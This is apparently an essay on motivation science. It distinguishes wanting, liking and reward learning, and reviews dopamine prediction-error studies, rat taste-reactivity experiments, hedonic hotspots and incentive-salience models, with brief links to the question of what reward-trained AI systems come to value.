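# Wanting versus liking, and whether brains come to value reward or its learned objects

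## Three meanings of reward, and how to tell what a learner values

Researchers who study motivation distinguish wanting, which is being drawn to pursue a thing, from liking, which is enjoying it when it comes. The two usually go together, but researchers have found ways to change one in an animal without changing the other. They also distinguish both from learning, the process by which a brain finds out what to pursue.

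A woman who has smoked for twenty years lights a cigarette after dinner and notices halfway through that she is getting very little out of it. Tomorrow she will light another. The question is whether she wants the cigarette itself, the pleasure that cigarettes used to give her, or the burst of brain activity that made her a smoker in the first place. The same question arises for a rat that presses a lever for food, and for anything else that learns from reward. Philosophers have long argued over whether people ultimately desire anything but pleasure. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, ask what a system will value after its developers have trained it by reward.

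### One word for three things

The question is harder than it needs to be because "reward" can mean three things. Suppose a monkey gets a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever. The juice is a *rewarding object*, something in the world that the monkey works for. The monkey presumably enjoys the taste, and that felt enjoyment is *pleasure*. An internal *reward signal*, which the monkey need not feel, also changes its brain so that it reaches for the lever sooner next time.

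Writers often switch between these meanings. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) observes that most people use the word for something they desire because it gives them conscious pleasure, which combines the object and the pleasure. Specialists are not much more consistent. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), the article behind the modern account of dopamine and learning, defines reward as the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state. Soon afterwards it uses "the reward" to mean the food or juice, and a couple of pages later to mean a number in an equation.

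Replacing "reward" with the more scientific-sounding "reinforcement" does not help, because that word also has several meanings, which Berridge and Robinson (1998) describe in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. For the psychologist Clark Hull it meant the strengthening of a habit, for B. F. Skinner a rise in the rate of a response, and for many later neuroscientists a hidden process hard to tell apart from pleasure. Some researchers had even inferred that reinforcement went down when animals worked *more* for a drug, although by Skinner's definition it went up. Berridge and Robinson argue that reward is several processes, that brain manipulations can separate them, and that reward need not be a felt event.

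### Learning what predicts what

In Pavlovian learning an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov repeatedly presented a neutral cue before food until the cue alone made his dogs salivate. The dogs did not have to do anything to get the food. In instrumental learning an animal learns what its own actions bring. Edward Thorndike set cats puzzles that they could solve only by trial and error, and he drew from their behaviour the law of effect: actions that lead to pleasant outcomes become more likely, and actions that lead to unpleasant ones less so. (The law already runs two of the three meanings together. Thorndike could watch the cats repeat an action, but he could not watch the pleasure.)

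A cue that regularly precedes food gains some of the food's effect on behavior. Animals approach the cue, and it can pass this effect on to another cue that precedes it, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. A *learned object* is a cue, thing, outcome or concept that has become attractive through pairing with a reward signal.

Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the late 1960s overturned the long-held idea that an animal will connect a cue with food whenever the two are paired closely and often enough. In the version that Schultz and colleagues describe, a light comes before food until the rat has fully learned the connection. Then a sound accompanies the light, and food follows just as reliably, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rat knows about the light blocks learning about the sound. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026)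 recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that changing the food can lift the block. If more food arrives than the light predicts, for example, the rat starts learning about the sound as well. The gap between what the animal expected and what it got therefore drives the learning.

### The recordings

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. The dopamine neurons discussed here are in the midbrain, in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres extend forward to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions and contains the nucleus accumbens in its lower part. By the 1990s researchers had several reasons to connect these neurons with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's action on its targets, and rats learn more slowly to press a bar for food when given drugs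 that block dopamine receptors.

Wolfram Schultz studied this question by recording single neurons in awake monkeys with a microelectrode. Over the years he recorded thousands of neurons, one at a time, in brains that hold more than two billion (Schultz, 2015). When a monkey touched a piece of apple or received a little juice in its mouth, its dopamine neurons fired the same short burst. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not trigger this burst. New sights and sounds did, but most of them only on the first few presentations. Each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons.

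Schultz's group trained monkeys to touch a lever when a small light came on, with juice for a correct response. At the start of training, most dopamine neurons fired just after the juice. After several days, the monkeys reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired at the light instead of after the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come. That was more than a second after the light, with no cue in between, so the neurons' activity must reflect when the juice was due. The neurons also fired in response to the juice again when it came half a second early or late.

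The burst vanishes once the monkey knows the juice is coming. People still enjoy food they expect, so the burst probably isn't simply the monkey's enjoyment of the juice.

### The prediction-error rule

Schultz and colleagues explained the pattern with temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. It gives every situation a value, written V, which is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. The learner's store of such estimates is its *value function*. At each moment the learner compares what it has just found out with what it expected:

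error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives at this step, such as a drop of juice worth 1. V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result is the *prediction error*. The learner then multiplies this error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the product to V(now).

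Suppose a tone comes just before juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, nothing predicts the tone, and nothing of value follows the juice. On the first trial the tone has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Adding half of that error raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the second trial the tone partly predicts the juice, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the tone's value rises to 0.75.

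| Trial | Value of the tone beforehand | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice comes | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error at the juice shrinks towards 0. The error at the tone grows, because an unpredicted tone moves the learner from a situation worth nothing to one worth something. Schultz saw this shift in the neurons. If the juice doesn't come once the tone is worth 1, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the dip in firing.

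Blocking falls out of the same arithmetic. Add a light to a tone that is already worth 1. Together they predict 1, the juice is 1, the error is 0, and the light gains nothing. Second-order conditioning does too. Sound the tone after a light and give no juice, and the step from light to tone still produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light gains 0.5 without any juice. (The example treats the tone as a single moment. Schultz and colleagues gave each time step after a cue its own adjustable weight, so that their model could learn when the juice was due, and they conceded that virtually nothing was known about how a brain does this.)

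Later experiments manipulated the neurons directly, which gives better evidence about cause than a resemblance between their firing and an equation. Dudhabhate and Costa single out a 2013 blocking experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons. The rats learned about a cue that blocking would normally have kept them from learning about, as if a real prediction error had occurred. When other groups suppressed the neurons, the effect was that of a negative prediction error. Many dopamine neurons do not behave this way, though, and the clearest examples of this behavior are in neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. On rival accounts, dopamine makes cues attractive or carries information about more than value.

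People use "reward" for both r and the error, which are both internal quantities, so we need to specify which one we mean before asking what a learner values. The error, which includes r as one component, changes the stored values. The dopamine burst matches the error, so it is the best candidate for the brain's reward signal.

### What the rule leaves open

In the worked example, only the tone's stored value changed. The rule has no term for the animal's idea of the signal, so it gives the same result whether or not the animal has such an idea or wants the signal. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has built an argument about trained AI systems on this point. But the rule does not exclude a desire for the signal. If an animal can recognise a situation that reliably brings the signal, that situation gains value in the same way as the tone.

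The signal is a single quantity that rises or falls, so which things gain value depends on the rest of the brain. Schultz and colleagues write that the signal drives learning "without indicating further details about the appetitive event". They point out that an animal with only this signal to guide it might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. The brain has to select which of the many sights, thoughts and movements around the time of the burst to strengthen, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. This is hard even for a rat in a maze, which may reach a dead end many steps after the wrong turn.

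A small simulation in the same article shows how little the rule does to settle what a learner values. A simulated creature looks around an arena that holds a blue, a green and a red block, with the most reward in the blue and the least in the red. It has three colour-sensitive units, each connected by one adjustable weight to a unit that computes the error. After some experience, the blue weight is largest and the red smallest. When the creature's gaze moves towards the blue block, value rises, the error turns positive, and the creature can use that rise to choose its direction. "It pursues blue things" and "it pursues positive errors" both fit every step the creature takes, and nothing in its three weights would make one description truer than the other.

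In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) distinguishes two roles that theorists want reward to play. They want it to be both a simple signal that updates a learner's estimates and what the learner is ultimately trying to get. In standard reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that temporal-difference learning belongs to, one number fills both roles by definition. In an animal, the signal may differ from what the animal is trying to get. De Font-Reaulx compares this with sight, where a signal from the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. The analogy shows that a signal can drive all of the learning without being what the learner cares about, but it does not prove the substantive claim that value works this way.

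### The choice test

To find out what a learner values, one has to offer it the reward signal and the object separately and see whether it takes either one without the other.

A button that makes the monkey's dopamine neurons fire but delivers no juice would provide the signal without the object. Getting the signal directly, without the events that normally cause it, is called *wireheading*. Ordinary juice, with the neurons' response to it suppressed, would provide the object without the signal. A monkey that valued only the signal would press the button and leave the juice, while one that valued only the juice would do the reverse. De Font-Reaulx applies the test to people. He argues that if people value the signal, their best possible life consists of pressing such a button, yet they tend to regard behaviour of that kind (he mentions compulsive doomscrolling) as pathological and can resist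 it on reflection. This is some evidence that the signal is not the final goal for humans, though people's considered opinions about pressing the button may not reliably predict what they would do with it in front of them.

Ordinary behaviour cannot show whether an animal values the juice, its taste or the dopamine signal, because the three occur together outside the laboratory. Recordings from trained monkeys do not separate them either. In a trained monkey, the dopamine burst comes at the light and the juice adds nothing to it, yet the monkey keeps working for the juice. If it sits still and gets no juice, its dopamine neurons dip. From the light onwards, the total error is 0 if the monkey drinks and −1 if it does not, so a monkey that cared only about the signal would also drink.

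This holds beyond the one case. Set γ to 1, keep the stored values fixed for the length of a trial, and add up the errors from any moment to the end. Each V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, apart from the value of the starting point:

sum of errors = total reward − V(start)

V(start) doesn't depend on what the animal does next, so the action that earns the most juice also produces the largest sum of errors. Watching an animal earn juice in the normal way therefore can't show whether it aims to maximize juice or the sum of errors.

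Even experiments that separate the different things called reward need careful interpretation. Berridge and colleagues note that animals will work to obtain a cue for food even when no food follows. This shows that food isn't the only thing they work for, but not whether they are working for the cue or the signal, because a trained cue sets off its own burst of the signal. Experiments in which animals press a lever to stimulate the brain have a similar problem. After a thousand presses, the lever may itself have become a learned object, and the animal may be drawn to it as other animals are drawn to a tone. Offering juice while suppressing the signal also becomes less informative over time, because suppressing the neurons works like a negative error and gradually lowers the value of whatever led to the juice. In both the lever and juice experiments, an animal's early choices are therefore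 better evidence than its later ones.

Pleasure could also explain an animal's response to either offer. The animal might press the button because the stimulation feels good, in which case it values the feeling and the signal is only the means. It might leave the juice because suppressing the neurons has made it taste worse. Its choices would look the same if it valued the signal itself, so telling the two explanations apart takes a measure of enjoyment that does not depend on what the animal chooses or how hard it works.

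## Liking: how pleasure is measured and where the brain produces it

In the 1980s most psychologists and neuroscientists thought that dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. The neuroscientist Roy Wise held that the brain translates dopamine activity into the experience of pleasure, euphoria or "yumminess". According to his *anhedonia hypothesis* (anhedonia is a loss of pleasure), a drug that blocks dopamine should take the pleasure out of food, sex and other drugs, and out of the sights and sounds that go with them. If Wise was right, the reward signal and pleasure are nearly the same thing, and there is little point in asking which of the two an animal values.

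He had good reasons. Food, sex and most addictive drugs activate dopamine systems, and many of those drugs make people euphoric. Rats on a dopamine-blocking drug often start working for food at their usual rate and then slow down, as rats do when the food stops coming, so it was natural to suppose that they no longer enjoyed it. The most dramatic evidence came when researchers destroyed rats' dopamine neurons with a toxin. These rats could still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignored food under their noses and starved unless someone fed them.

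Berridge and Robinson point out that nearly all of this evidence concerns what animals do to get food. A rat that still enjoyed food but no longer felt drawn to it would slow down and starve in the same way. Wise later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure. Berridge had believed it too, and he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that his own experiments on rats changed his mind.

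### Reading a rat's face

Babies stick out their tongues at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, even on the day they are born. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice do much the same, and the movements are most alike in closely related species. A gorilla gapes more slowly than a mouse, but each gape lasts about as long as the animal's size would predict. Berridge (2009), in *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards*, takes these shared patterns as a sign that the reactions have a common evolutionary source.

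In the *taste-reactivity test*, researchers score the reactions to taste that Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren described in rats. An experimenter implants a thin tube that opens inside the rat's cheek and later runs a little liquid through it (one millilitre over one minute in Berridge and Robinson's experiments). A mirror under the transparent floor reflects the rat's face into a video camera, and a scorer reviews the recording in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. Paw licks and rhythmic or sideways tongue protrusions count as liking. Gapes, chin rubs, face washing, flailing forelimbs and treading paws count as aversion. Plain mouth movements and letting the liquid drip out count as neutral. Some movements come in long runs, so the scorer counts tongue protrusions in two-second units and paw licks in five-second units to keep any one movement from dominating the total.

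The rat receives the liquid whether or not it wants it, and does not have to find, choose or work for it, so the test can measure enjoyment separately from pursuit.

The reactions register more than sweetness, because they also change with the rat's bodily state and past experience. Hungry rats show more liking for a sweet taste than full ones. Rats normally gape at very salty water, but rats short of sodium lick their paws and stick out their tongues at it, then go back to gaping once they have enough. If a rat tastes something sweet and an injection of lithium chloride then makes it sick, it gapes at that taste the next time.

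Nader and colleagues suggested that the sweetness reading could still hold if learning changes the taste itself, so that a rat that was once sick now has an illusion of something bitter. People, unlike rats, can report what they taste. Those who have been sick after a sweet food say that it tastes as sweet as ever but is now unpleasant. Hunger makes people rate sugar as more pleasant but not as sweeter. The evidence from salt is less clear, because a lack of sodium may also change how strong salt tastes. Still, a stronger taste would hardly explain why sodium-deprived rats start to like water that was already too salty for them.

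The reactions also do not always match whether a rat eats or drinks. A full rat refuses more food, and its liking reactions decline, but it does not start to gape, even after swallowing up to a tenth of its body weight in a rich solution. The mismatch is clearer still in rats with damage to the central amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and motivation. When short of sodium, they react to a salt solution as favourably as healthy rats do, yet they fail to drink it.

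### Rats with almost no dopamine

Berridge, Venier and Robinson first tested the anhedonia hypothesis this way in 1989. They injected 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, into rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and drinking but reacted normally to sweet, sour and bitter tastes. They had lost 85 per cent of their dopamine on average, but the remainder might have been enough for pleasure. Nobody had measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where more had probably survived. The damage might also have disconnected the rats' facial reactions from the rest of the brain, so that their brainstems went on producing reflexes while the rats felt no pleasure.

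Berridge and Robinson designed their 1998 experiments to address these objections. They injected the toxin into twenty-eight rats at a point where the fibres to the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum run close together, and gave ten control rats a harmless injection. They fed the damaged rats by stomach tube and excluded any that ate even a mouthful on their own, because they needed animals that no longer wanted food. Twelve rats completed the first series of tests. Eight of these had lost more than 98 per cent of the dopamine in the upper striatum, and three of the eight had lost more than 99 per cent in both the upper striatum and the accumbens.

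The damaged rats showed at least as much liking for sugar as the controls. The group of eight averaged 5.9 liking reactions to the controls' 3.3, though this excess was absent in the three most depleted rats. The damaged rats also showed more liking for strong sugar water than for weak, and the same aversion to bitter quinine as the controls.

The second experiment tested whether the damaged rats' facial reactions still reflected learning that depends on the forebrain. A rat whose brainstem has been cut off from its forebrain cannot learn to dislike a taste that made it sick. The experimenters gave eight damaged rats and seven controls a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by lithium chloride. Both groups' reactions shifted equally from liking to aversion. In the third experiment, diazepam (Valium), which makes food more palatable to normal rats, increased liking reactions as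 much in damaged rats as in controls, even though the damaged rats had by then refused food for four weeks.

The critical comparison rests on just three rats, and their results are a little ragged. After the sickness training two of them stopped showing any liking for the drink and the third showed as much as before, though all three showed much more aversion. Diazepam tripled their liking reactions from about 5 to 14, which was not statistically significant in so small a group. None of this looks like a loss of pleasure, but I would not want to rest the whole case on it.<br>

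The review *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice genetically engineered to have no dopamine. After a dose of caffeine, which got them moving without dopamine, the mice learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze. They showed what they had learned after levodopa, a drug the brain turns into dopamine, restored their supply. The experimenters concluded that mice need dopamine to seek food but not to like it or learn about it. However, a maze tests liking less directly than facial reactions do.

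Drugs that block dopamine provide another check, because they act too quickly for the brain to adapt as it might after permanent damage. Treit and Berridge found that one such drug, haloperidol, left rats' reactions to sugar and quinine unchanged. But when Parker and colleagues used a different blocker, pimozide, liking for sugar faded over a ten-minute infusion and aversion to quinine rose. A joint study resolved the disagreement by showing that pimozide generally had no effect in the first minute and later weakened both liking and aversion reactions, which suggests that the rats had trouble keeping up the movements. The extra aversion to quinine was an artefact that arose because drugged rats moved around less, so their faces were in front of the camera for longer.

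These experiments show that rats can like food without dopamine, but as Berridge and Robinson concede, dopamine might still add to liking when it is present. Peciña and colleagues tested this in 2003 by raising dopamine in mice. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites their work as evidence that raised dopamine makes animals run more eagerly towards sweet food, and eat more, without reliably changing their liking reactions. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review by another research group, also denies that raised dopamine makes food more pleasant. It draws on experiments by John Salamone in which dopamine affected how hard animals would work for the better of two foods, but not which one they preferred when both were free.

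### The places that amplify liking

Brain scans alone can't show where liking comes from. Pleasant food activates the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula, the amygdala, the accumbens and other regions, and some of this activity must result from the pleasure rather than cause it. Researchers therefore change the activity at one small site and count the liking reactions that follow.

Opioids, unlike dopamine, increase liking. The brain makes its own opioids, which morphine and heroin imitate. Morphine injected into the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, increases liking reactions to sweet tastes and reduces aversion. In 2005, Peciña and Berridge narrowed the effect down to what they called a *hedonic hotspot*, which in rats takes up about a cubic millimetre in the upper front quarter of the shell's inner side. Berridge reports that a drug injection in a hotspot can double the number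 of liking reactions to a sweet taste. Endocannabinoids, the brain's counterparts to the active ingredients of marijuana, also amplify liking in the accumbens hotspot.

Opioids can increase a rat's wanting for food across a much larger area of the brain than the hotspot, so a rat that eats more after an opioid injection does not necessarily enjoy its food more. Inside the hotspot, opioids increase both wanting and liking. Wanting is therefore easier to change on its own than liking is, since dopamine changes only wanting and stimulating a hotspot usually changes both. The rats on diazepam were an exception, because their liking increased but they still refused to eat.

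A second hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. Rats with damage to this region gape even at sweet food, which rats that had lost dopamine never did. A third site is probably the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem, where drugs of the diazepam family increase liking. Berridge thinks these sites work together as a single system. Almost all the evidence concerns tastes, though, so the same few cubic millimetres may not produce the enjoyment of music or company.

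### What people report

People can say how much they enjoy something, so researchers can test directly whether dopamine drugs change pleasure. Berridge and Robinson collected the studies up to 1998. Brauer and de Wit gave volunteers amphetamine, which increases dopamine, together with the dopamine blocker pimozide. Pimozide did not change how much the volunteers said they liked the amphetamine, but its highest dose reduced how much they said they wanted it. Haney and colleagues tried the reverse, giving cocaine users a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. The users wanted cocaine more and liked it less. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, find sweet tastes at least as pleasant as other people do.

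Some studies do suggest that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure. Dopamine blockers reduced the euphoria from amphetamine in two of the ten studies that Brauer and colleagues reviewed, typically at doses that were unpleasant in themselves. When cocaine users watched a video of someone preparing crack, haloperidol reduced their craving and, to a lesser extent, the "high" they got from watching. Berridge and Robinson reply that people are poor at telling their own wanting and liking apart. That may well be true, but it weakens the self-reports that support their view just as much.

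The strongest evidence that dopamine contributes to pleasure comes from music. In a 2019 study, Ferreri and colleagues gave people levodopa or risperidone, which blocks dopamine. Levodopa strengthened their responses to music and risperidone weakened them, and the review *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* concludes that dopamine has a causal role in musical pleasure. Scans also show dopamine release in the accumbens while people listen and in another part of the striatum while they anticipate what is coming. One possible reply is that much of the enjoyment of music is anticipation, so a drug could increase enjoyment by acting on wanting. Establishing this would take an experiment that separates enjoyment from wanting.

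Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine produces pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, maintain that it produces wanting but not the pleasure of consuming what one wanted. *The therapeutic use of music for chronic pain*, published in January 2026, cites the levodopa result as causal evidence for dopamine's role in the rewards of music, including pleasure.

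Studies in rats measure liking without ratings, so Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, designed a human experiment that resembles the animal ones. They gave each of 131 volunteers amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, and rated how much they wanted and liked each one. Electrodes on the face recorded the muscles used in frowning and smiling.

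Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking, but both made people squeeze less hard for the milk and frown more while they waited to try for it. During the milk or the stroke, people on placebo smiled more at what they liked more, while on naltrexone this relationship reversed. Korb and colleagues read this as a sign that opioids, not dopamine, support the enjoyment itself.

That conclusion is stronger than their data support. After correction for the number of tests, the effect on smiling missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09), though a separate Bayesian analysis supported the difference between naltrexone and placebo. The amisulpride group fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. The dose of amisulpride was also fairly low, and Korb and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few volunteers to detect small effects. The experiment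 gives some support to a role for opioids in enjoyment, but it can't rule out a role for dopamine.

The role of opioids in liking is unsettled in people too. Korb and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blocking opioids made erotic pictures less pleasurable and stimulating opioid receptors made attractive faces more appealing. But in the trial reported in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, naltrexone reduced wanting and did not change liking, the opposite of what the hotspots would suggest, and amisulpride had no robust effect on either. Morphine did not change facial reactions to a pleasant touch in *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*. A pill reaches the whole brain, while an injection into a rat's hotspot reaches a cubic millimetre of it, so these trials would be a weak test of the rat findings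 whatever their results.

### Whether a liking reaction is a feeling

Babies born without a forebrain still make the normal faces at sweet and bitter tastes, and so do rats whose forebrain has been surgically disconnected from the brainstem. It is hard to be confident that either feels pleasure. Some critics conclude that the reactions are reflexes and don't measure enjoyment.

Berridge answers by comparing liking reactions with crying. A baby without a forebrain can cry, but nobody thinks an ordinary baby's crying is just a brainstem reflex, because in an intact brain the forebrain controls it. The hotspot experiments show that the forebrain also controls liking reactions, since a drug delivered there changes the facial response. He also suspects that the brainstem itself contributes something to pleasure, and that even a rat whose brainstem is disconnected from its forebrain may have a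 trace of liking, though not necessarily a conscious one.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux raises a more basic objection. He argues that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that the best evidence for one is what a person says. On his view, science cannot determine whether a rat feels anything. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further and denies that animals have emotions such as anger, arguing that they lack the concepts needed to construct them. In his 2018 article, Berridge replies that we have no certainty about other people's feelings either, so demanding it only for animals is a double standard. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that rats feel nothing, but it gives no reason to think that they have feelings.

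Berridge also argues that people can have emotional reactions without feeling them. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. Their reported mood did not change, but those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. In another experiment, cocaine users chose a very weak dose of cocaine over salt water, although they reported no effect from it. But pouring, paying and choosing are measures of wanting, so these experiments are better evidence of unfelt wanting than of unfelt liking.

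If Berridge is right that liking can occur without being felt, a rat's tongue protrusions don't prove that it feels pleasure, and he and Robinson don't claim that they do. The best reason to connect these reactions with felt pleasure is that hunger, sickness and a lack of salt change them in the same direction as they change what people say they enjoy. The reactions are therefore reasonable evidence about pleasure in a rat with an intact brain, but much weaker evidence in an animal whose forebrain is missing or disconnected.

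## Wanting: what incentive salience is and how it differs from prediction

Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine still liked sugar, but they starved unless someone fed them. Berridge and Robinson call what the rats had lost *incentive salience*, or wanting. It is a pull that the brain gives to a cue or an object, and it makes an animal notice the thing, approach it and work to get it. The pull depends on dopamine and can act on a person who has no conscious desire for the thing.

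Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, compare incentive salience to a magnet. A smoker who has not thought about cigarettes all morning sees a packet on someone's desk, and for a few seconds wanting makes it hard for her to look at anything else. Liking would come later, if at all, when she smoked one.

*Cognitive desire* is wanting in the everyday sense, a conscious wish based on beliefs. A man with toothache wants to see the dentist because he believes the dentist will help, though nothing about the visit attracts him. Incentive salience is a pull that requires no such belief. Berridge and his colleagues refer to it as "wanting", in quotation marks, and the review *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their explanation that it need not involve a conscious goal. The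 overview *wanting and liking* gives compulsive phone-checking as an everyday example of being drawn to something without enjoying it. The pull and the cognitive desire are usually directed at the same object, and the pull then increases the person's motivation to carry out a plan they already have.

Wanting is harder to separate from prediction, because a cue usually has to predict something good before it becomes attractive. Berridge traces his theory to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for food takes on some of the food's power to attract. Toates added in the 1980s that the cue's power, like the food's, depends on the animal's bodily state at the time. A restaurant sign attracts a hungry person more than someone who has just eaten, though both know equally well what is inside. Zhang and colleagues state this more precisely, claiming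 that a cue's pull equals its learned value only if the animal is in a state similar to the one in which it learned that value. If the state changes, the pull can change at once while the stored prediction stays the same.

### Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer

An ordinary lever-pressing experiment cannot isolate wanting, because a rat that presses harder for sugar when drugged may be enjoying the sugar more, or the drug may be strengthening whatever the rat did just before the sugar arrived. *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* avoids both problems by testing whether a cue for sugar makes an animal work harder when no sugar comes.

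Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, used this test on rats. For two weeks the rats learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets, while the other did nothing. Then the experimenters locked the levers and, fifty times, turned on a light for thirty seconds and followed it with three free pellets. The rats had never pressed a lever with the light on, so they could not have formed a habit of pressing when it came on. For a control group, the light and the pellets came at unrelated times.

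In the test, the levers moved again when pressed, but pressing them produced nothing. The light came on five times in half an hour regardless of what the rat did, so it could not serve as a reward for pressing. Before each session, the experimenters injected amphetamine or a harmless liquid into the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Each rat received the harmless liquid and all three doses of amphetamine on different days.

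Amphetamine had little effect on how much the rats pressed the sugar lever while the light was off. When the light came on, pressing rose with the dose, to nearly 400 per cent of the baseline, and it fell back when the light went off. The light did not make the drugged rats press the useless lever more. In the control group, for which the light predicted nothing, the light did not change amphetamine's effect on either lever.

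The light was mounted on the sugar lever, so the rats might just have been going to the light and hitting the lever when they got there. Wyvell and Berridge therefore trained another group with a sound from speakers on the wall. Amphetamine still raised pressing during the sound to more than twice its drug-free level. Without amphetamine, the light's effect on the main group narrowly missed statistical significance, and the effect of the cues was reliable only when the experimenters combined the two groups.

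They measured liking in a separate set of rats by running a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine into their mouths. With this mixture, either a rise in liking or a fall in aversion could show up, but amphetamine caused neither. If anything, liking reactions became rarer. Eleven rats are too few to rule out a small increase in liking, but that would hardly explain such a large change in pressing.

The opposite manipulation supports the same conclusion. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues found that dopamine-blocking drugs reduced how much a food cue increased rats' pressing, but did not affect how much the rats pressed without the cue. Dopamine therefore seems to matter more for the cue's effect than for whatever keeps a rat pressing without it.

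Edmund Rolls's theory of motivation, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives a reason to doubt any deep split between wanting and liking. Genes have to specify which things an animal should seek. According to Rolls, the same specification makes the animal work for a thing and produces its emotional response on getting it, so each goal needs to be specified only once. This plausibly explains why wanting and liking usually agree. But two processes that begin from the same specification can still use different chemistry further on, in which case a drug could change one without changing the other, as amphetamine did here.

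### A multiplier for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues built the animal's present state into the mathematics of learning. When a learner's predictions have become accurate, the prediction error is 0, so the stored value of a cue is r + γV(next). Their formula for the cue's pull changes only the first term:

pull = r̃(r, κ) + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that comes directly with the cue. The new quantity, κ (kappa), is a positive number that represents the current state of the body and the brain's dopamine systems. It is 1 if that state is the same as during training, more than 1 if hunger or a drug has made the animal more responsive, and less than 1 after a large meal. The term r̃ is r adjusted for κ. In the simpler of the two versions, r̃ = κ × r.

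Suppose a rat hears a tone, then a click, and then gets sugar worth 1, and suppose γ is 0.8. The click's stored value is 1, because the sugar comes directly with it. The tone's stored value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Now suppose a drug raises the rat's κ from 1 to 3.

| Cue | Stored value | Pull when κ = 1 | Pull when κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (early) | 0.8 | (1 × 0) + 0.8 = 0.8 | (3 × 0) + 0.8 = 0.8 |
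| Click (late) | 1 | (1 × 1) + 0 = 1 | (3 × 1) + 0 = 3 |

The drug triples the pull of the click on its very next presentation, although the rat has learned nothing new. The tone's pull stays the same because no reward comes directly with the tone, so κ has nothing to multiply. When the drug wears off, the click's pull returns to 1. The stored values never change, so the animal's estimate of what is coming stays accurate while its motivation goes up and down. (Zhang and colleagues point out that economists use a formula of this shape, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It gives extra weight to whatever is available now.)

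They compared the model with recordings from the ventral pallidum, the region whose destruction makes rats gape at sugar. The rats had learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Normally the neurons responded most to the first cue, the earliest signal that sugar was coming. After an injection of amphetamine, or a month after a series of large doses, their response shifted towards the second cue. The shift appeared from the first presentations, before the rats could have learned anything about sugar in their new state, and the response to the sugar itself did not change.

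The model predicts a shift in that direction but does not fit the recordings completely. In the table, the second cue has the stronger pull even without a drug, so neurons that carried only pull should have favoured that cue then too. These neurons seem to carry a mixture of prediction and pull, in proportions that the drug changes. The test also relies on an assumption, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that prediction peaks at the first cue and motivation at the second. Their evidence is that the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish far more often during the second cue.

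### The lever that meant salt

A shortage of salt is a natural way to change an animal's state, unlike amphetamine. Laboratory rats have never experienced one, because their food contains plenty of salt. An experimenter can therefore put a rat into a bodily state that is new to it and see how it responds to a cue it already knows.

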